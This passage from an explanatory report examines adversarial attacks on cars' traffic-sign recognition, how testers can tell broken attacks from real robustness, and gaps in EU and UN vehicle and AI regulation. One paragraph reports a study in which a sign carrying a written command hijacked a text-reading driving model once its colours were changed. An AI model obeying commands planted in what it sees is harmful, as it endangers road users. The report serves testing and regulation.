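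The corresponding limit for a fake sign is a genuine sign. One of the two cars in the DiffSign test does not support stop signs, so the team used other signs. If they had tested it with fake stop signs, it would have scored as perfectly robust. McAfee noted in 2020 that the newest Teslas did not appear to support sign recognition.

The clean-sign check matters most for a defended system. NutNet, which protected person detectors well in the comparison of patch defences, reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another defence, NAPGuard, preserved recognition of 97% of genuine signs, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

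A tester using a fake sign also has to check that the poster is not simply a readable picture of the real one. In the DiffSign paper's survey of 121 people, only 21% saw a real sign in DiffSign's images, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. A second control removed the part of the method that targets the detector. Success in the digital tests then fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limit signs, so the images' general style does not explain the result.

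Filming each pass helps to show where an attack failed. If the recorded video doesn't fool the source model, then printing, light or distance has ruined the attack, and the car's correct answer is no evidence of robustness. If the video fools the source model but the sign doesn't fool the car, the attack still worked under road conditions but did not transfer. The car might be more robust than the source model or merely different from it, and only further attacks can help to decide which.

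Black-box attacks, a remedy used in digital tests, are hardly practical on a commercial car. Such an attack can need 100,000 queries for a single image, which would take about ten weeks of non-stop driving at one pass of the sign per minute. Morgulis and colleagues could not avoid the driving by putting the car in front of their television screen, because its recognition system worked only while the car was moving. A manufacturer could remove this obstacle by letting the auditor feed images directly into the system.

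### Why success may fall as the alteration grows

As in a digital sweep, true robustness cannot rise as the limit on the altered area increases, provided that the attacker may alter less than the limit. However, the measured attack success of a single series of printed signs may fall as the altered area grows, for reasons other than a faulty test.

A larger pattern may fit the source model more closely and transfer less well. It may also trigger a filter that rejects implausible signs, or change the sign so much that the detector no longer finds one. These made-up counts, for 20 passes at each size, show the last case in an attack meant to make the car read a wrong limit:

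| Share of the sign altered | Correct limit | Wrong limit | No sign shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 15% | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The attack's success seems to peak at 15%, but correct readings fall throughout. Testers should therefore record each outcome separately, as Morgulis and colleagues did, and look for a steady decline in correct readings. If correct readings rise, testers should examine the filter or the transfer more closely. A filter that restores the right answer when the alteration is large is a real defence, but an attacker can respond by making smaller alterations.

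An attack's success rate need not change steadily with distance, because photographs taken at 5 and 20 metres are different images rather than stronger and weaker versions of the same one. In the outdoor tests, DiffSign's fake speed limit fooled Faster R-CNN in 53% of frames within 5 metres, 100% between 5 and 15 metres, and 70% between 25 and 30 metres. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while the fake speed limit stayed above 96% in both.

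An attack can also succeed more often in physical tests than in digital ones. DETR detected the fake as a stop sign in 42% of the digital scenes but in 99% of the outdoor frames, which were filmed from a car's viewpoint, approaching the sign head-on in good light.

A test needs to cover the distances at which the car has to make its decision. In ten simulated drives per attack, DiffSign made the vehicle stop every time and the older attacks never did. The DiffSign paper attributes this to range, since SIB works only up to about 15 metres, too late to affect the vehicle's decision, while DiffSign works from 30 metres. By this standard, a recent test of a defence is very limited. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) photographed one altered speed-limit sign from four distances and showed the pictures to four classifiers. The classifiers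 were right in 6 of 16 cases without the defence and 12 of 16 with it. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The alteration was also generated using other models, and the paper leaves attacks on the defended network itself to future work.

Shorter viewing time makes hiding attacks succeed more often and inventing attacks less often. At twice the speed, the car in the earlier example gets 15 frames instead of 30. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames then succeeds on 21% of passes instead of 4%, while an inventing attack that works in 5% of frames succeeds on 54% instead of 79%. If tests at different speeds showed neither change, that would suggest that the car's answer does not depend on what the camera sees during the approach.

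Small details of a sign's appearance can matter as much as its size or distance. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports a study from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a sign with a written command failed to mislead a driving model that reads text, but succeeded after the researchers changed its colours. A tester who tried only the first colour scheme would have recorded that the model passed. The team used simulations and a miniature car rather than commercial vehicles.

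### How manufacturers have replied

Tesla acknowledged McAfee's findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. Mobileye replied that the altered sign would fool a person too, and did not regard the test as an attack. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. But people who read the number as 85 would not have noticed it either, so this does not show whether the sign fooled them. Asking people which number they saw would have been a better test.

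Mobileye also said that autonomous vehicles would use map data and other technologies to back up the camera. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, cannot correct a misread sign, so a map is one of the few independent sources available. A map would help most when the camera misreads a permanent speed limit and least when a sign is new or temporary.

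McAfee found that the same alteration did not fool a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, though it calls its testing very limited. Mobileye may well have fixed the weakness. But the researchers had found the alteration by experimenting on the older camera, so it could also have failed because it transfers poorly to the new one. A fair comparison would repeat the search on the new camera with as many attempts.

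Public replies to the newer work are scarce. UC Irvine's announcement contains none, and the DiffSign team hid the brands of its two cars as part of responsible disclosure. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes disclosing its findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two camera manufacturers, but its experiments used only open models and data. Those companies have access to the gradients that outside researchers lack, so they could run the missing test.

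## What vehicle and AI rules ask of a robustness test

A manufacturer that tests its sign classifier with a broken attack gets a high robustness score and may honestly believe it. No binding EU rule in force for vehicles in late 2026 specifically requires the manufacturer to show that the attack worked.

An authority has to approve each new type of car before a company can sell it in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the duties behind this approval also apply, at least indirectly, to service providers in the development project, so a company that supplies only the neural network cannot ignore them.

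The most relevant rules are UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems, and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. The draft standard prEN 18282 would add detail to Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

| Text | Legal force for vehicles | Adversarial inputs | Attacks, budgets or sweeps | Competence of the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding on new cars in the EU | Not named, but open to "any other relevant risk" | None named | Authorities need staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment |
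| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as published | Binding on fully automated vehicles | Not named | None named | Assessors need expertise in vehicle safety standards and an understanding of cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No direct force | Named | None named | Not covered in the article |
| prEN 18282 | None, and voluntary even when final | Defined | Headings on choosing attacks and on the attacker's knowledge | No heading for it |

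### Vehicle cybersecurity

Regulation 155 has covered all newly registered cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, and to carry out appropriate and sufficient tests of its security measures before approval. An annex lists threats to consider, such as attacks on back-end servers, wireless communication and software updates. Altered road signs are not on the list, but attacks with them have succeeded in tests on production cars, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that they are not a relevant risk.

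The regulation does not define "appropriate and sufficient" for an adversarial test. The classifier in the German example scores about 99% under PGD because it rounds its colour values, and its manufacturer could file that score as proof that the protection works. The authority must employ people with cybersecurity skills, but someone who knows how to break into a car's internal network may never have used BPDA.

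The authority also has a vehicle tested, mainly for the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. An outside test for altered signs is therefore less likely if the manufacturer rates them as a low risk.

The documentation rules have a similar gap. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, divides the manufacturer's documentation into two parts. The authority keeps the formal package for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The manufacturer may keep the additional material, but has to open it for inspection at the time of approval. Attack settings and saved images would probably be in this additional material, so an inspector could see them but would have to know to ask for them.

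### Automated driving systems

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route between two hubs, and automated parking. It does not cover an ordinary car with a sign assistant. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues review the regulation's twelve groups of performance requirements in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, the final report on this subject from the French research project PRISSMA. The requirements cover critical traffic situations, system failures and cybersecurity, among other things, but none of them refers to an AI component. A neural network that reads signs therefore has to meet the same requirements as any other software, with no extra test for the ways it can fail.

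The same regulation does require a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers how well the simulation reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are correct, whether it suits its purpose, and what training its users need. Regulators could ask the same questions about an attack program, since its output is also worthless if the program is faulty.

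UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, refers manufacturers to Regulation 155 for proof of their security measures, so it has the same gaps described above. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. Its drafters built it around a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is safe enough. An assessor can challenge any of that evidence, including a robustness score, but must first recognise that the score is suspicious.

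### The AI Act and its exception for vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. The paragraph doesn't specify an attack, a budget or a check on the test. The Act's documentation rules require the testing procedures, the robustness metrics and signed test reports, but a signed report of a test that used a broken attack would satisfy their wording.

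Even this general duty does not apply directly to vehicles. The Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. Products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Vehicle type approval is in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows which provisions apply to Section B products after the latest changes, and Article 15 is not among them. A sign reader that controls a car's speed would probably count as a high-risk safety component, because its failure endangers people, but it would still be exempt from Article 15.

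Some of the articles that do apply amend the vehicle laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI in vehicles. Article 15 can therefore shape a future vehicle regulation. Until the Commission adopts one, an approval authority cannot use the article as a ground to reject a weak adversarial test.

The European Parliament and Council made these changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026. The regulation also postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). Lawmakers hurried the postponement through amid doubts that companies and regulators would be ready. Article 15 still won't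 apply to vehicles from the 2028 date, because the postponement leaves the exception for Section B in place.

During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving all the laws in Section A to Section B. The Council of the EU (2026) found no support for this among the member states. In its negotiating note of April 2026, the Council warned that the affected sectors "would be largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future, and that the change would fragment the law. The note was about medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery, but the quoted description applies equally to vehicles because they were already in Section B.

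### A page on adversarial testing

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to spell out what Article 15(5) requires. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider's system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements if the provider follows the standard. prEN 18282 does not yet have this status. It is written for high-risk systems but can also apply to others, so a car manufacturer could adopt it voluntarily.

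The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't put a number on "small". Most of a perturbation sweep lies outside that definition, since changing an image by half the pixel range is not a small perturbation. A tester who looks only for such adversarial examples might see no reason to test the large perturbations that reveal a broken attack. Conspicuous stickers on a road sign may not count as small perturbations either, although they should come under the draft's broader term "model evasion", which covers any attack that can alter correct behaviour on specific inputs.

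A separate clause on adversarial testing has four parts: general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Together they take up roughly a page in both the European edition and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's edition. The acceptance criteria for all the draft's security tests, including those for poisoned training data and stolen information, take less than a page. That leaves no room for a list of budgets by application or detailed instructions for a sweep. A requirement to prove that the attack works has no separate heading, but it would fit in one sentence, most naturally under test design.

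The draft also lets providers use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify it in their documentation. This makes sense for a camera system whose makers cannot compute a useful gradient through every component. But it could also excuse a manufacturer that replaces a difficult adaptive attack with an easy one, unless the assessor asks whether the easy attack can break anything.

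### Voluntary standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it binds manufacturers only if a law, contract or authority adopts it. It mainly addresses unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, design errors and hardware faults. An altered sign exploits such an insufficiency, but the specification starts from accidents rather than from an attacker who searches for the worst input. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey completed shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how strongly a network's behaviour depends on its data and in covering the system's whole life cycle.

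The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and sets no requirements. Part 2, from 2023, is a voluntary standard on using formal methods to try to prove mathematically that a network's output stays stable across a stated range of inputs.

Like the certificates from randomised smoothing, a correct formal proof can understate a network's robustness but not overstate it. The proof depends on the stated range, so a manufacturer that enters the wrong pixel scale can produce a useless proof. Ullrich and colleagues consider formal safety proofs infeasible for today's complex driving systems, whose behaviour depends on data from both training and operation. Testers will therefore still need attacks to evaluate large perception networks.

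prEN 18282 has no normative references, meaning that it makes no other standard compulsory for its users. A provider could follow it without opening either ISO document. ETSI, another European standards body, covers adversarial attacks in a 2024 technical report on the security testing of AI, but this too is guidance without legal force.

### PRISSMA and the BSI's A5

Audit frameworks could fill some of these gaps because they address the testing process. PRISSMA, a project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, brought together the French testing laboratory LNE, research institutes and companies. Its report recommends tests and audits for automated transport systems that use AI. The discussion of robustness covers adversarial perturbations, stickers on stop signs, and 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption such as noise, blur and weather effects. The report also compares the strengths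 and weaknesses of simulation, test tracks, real roads, audits and monitoring in service.

Its appendix lists requirements for a future approval process. They have no legal force, but whoever defines the scope of an approval is supposed to justify leaving any of them out. This would help with adversarial tests, because outsiders can question an omission more easily when it is recorded with a reason.

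BSI (2023) told a conference that methods and tools for auditing AI either did not exist or were not yet practical enough. Its A5 draft of July 2026 is meant to supply some of them. According to usd, the draft was available only in German, and the first published criteria form a baseline module that does not depend on technology or application. Perturbation budgets would therefore have to come from a later module or from the auditor, as in the trial with the 50 requirements.

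The audit method follows ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work other than financial audits. It requires auditors to be competent and independent, and to gather sufficient and appropriate evidence. An auditor who knows about gradient masking could reasonably reject a PGD result as inappropriate evidence if the same attack failed to break an undefended network. But ISAE 3000 was not written for neural networks, so this judgement depends on the individual auditor.

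BSI's earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* cautions that having an audit report does not show that a service is robust enough for a given use. It says customers should make their own risk assessment and bear the remaining risk. That is workable for a company buying a cloud service, but pedestrians cannot assess a car's audit for themselves, so an approval authority has to judge the evidence on the public's behalf.

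### Prescribed tests or general duties

A rule can prescribe the attack and its budget, or it can only require adequate testing. The PRISSMA report leans towards common tests. Régnier and colleagues want "objective and unambiguous common references, metrics and evaluation methodologies" so that users can compare products. AutoAttack shows how much a shared test can achieve. When Croce and Hein used it, they measured lower accuracy than had been reported for nearly every defence they tried. A fixed test also gives a small manufacturer a clear target and makes it harder for a large one to negotiate an easier test.

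A prescribed attack can go out of date faster than legislators can replace it. If a rule had required 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, feature scattering would have passed and standard adversarial training would have failed, although standard adversarial training is more accurate under AutoAttack. Requiring AutoAttack instead would have fixed this case, but the version of "Ensemble everything everywhere" that a better attack later broke would still have passed.

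Developers can also train for a known test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Even developers with no intent to deceive can produce a neural network that passes a robustness test but fails against other attacks, because they trained it against the prescribed attack. Early networks trained against FGSM, for example, resisted that attack but not PGD.

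Ullrich and colleagues call for more open standards and regulations, which would act as non-binding guidelines, encourage new approaches and leave room for future technology. Tramèr and colleagues' experience with thirteen defences supports the technical case for openness, because no single attack strategy would have broken them all. prEN 18282 is similarly open where it allows alternative measures.

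General duties have a drawback too. If the classifier in the German trial had passed under its weak attack, the manufacturer could have presented the result as evidence of adequate testing, and an authority would have had little basis for rejecting it.

The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a rule can leave the choice of attack open and still prescribe checks on it. It could require testers to report accuracy at several perturbation budgets up to the full pixel range, run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model, and measure the saved images separately. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly hold that an evaluation must pass the binarization test to be credible. These checks should remain useful as attacks improve. For example, an attack allowed the full pixel range will still be able to turn any image a uniform grey, which removes the information needed to classify it.

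A manufacturer could still cheat by submitting an attack that works at very large perturbation budgets but is deliberately weak at the required one. The authority therefore also needs the right to run its own attacks on the complete system, with access to the network's gradients. Regulation 155 already provides for outside tests and inspection of a manufacturer's material, but it does not mention gradients or model parameters.
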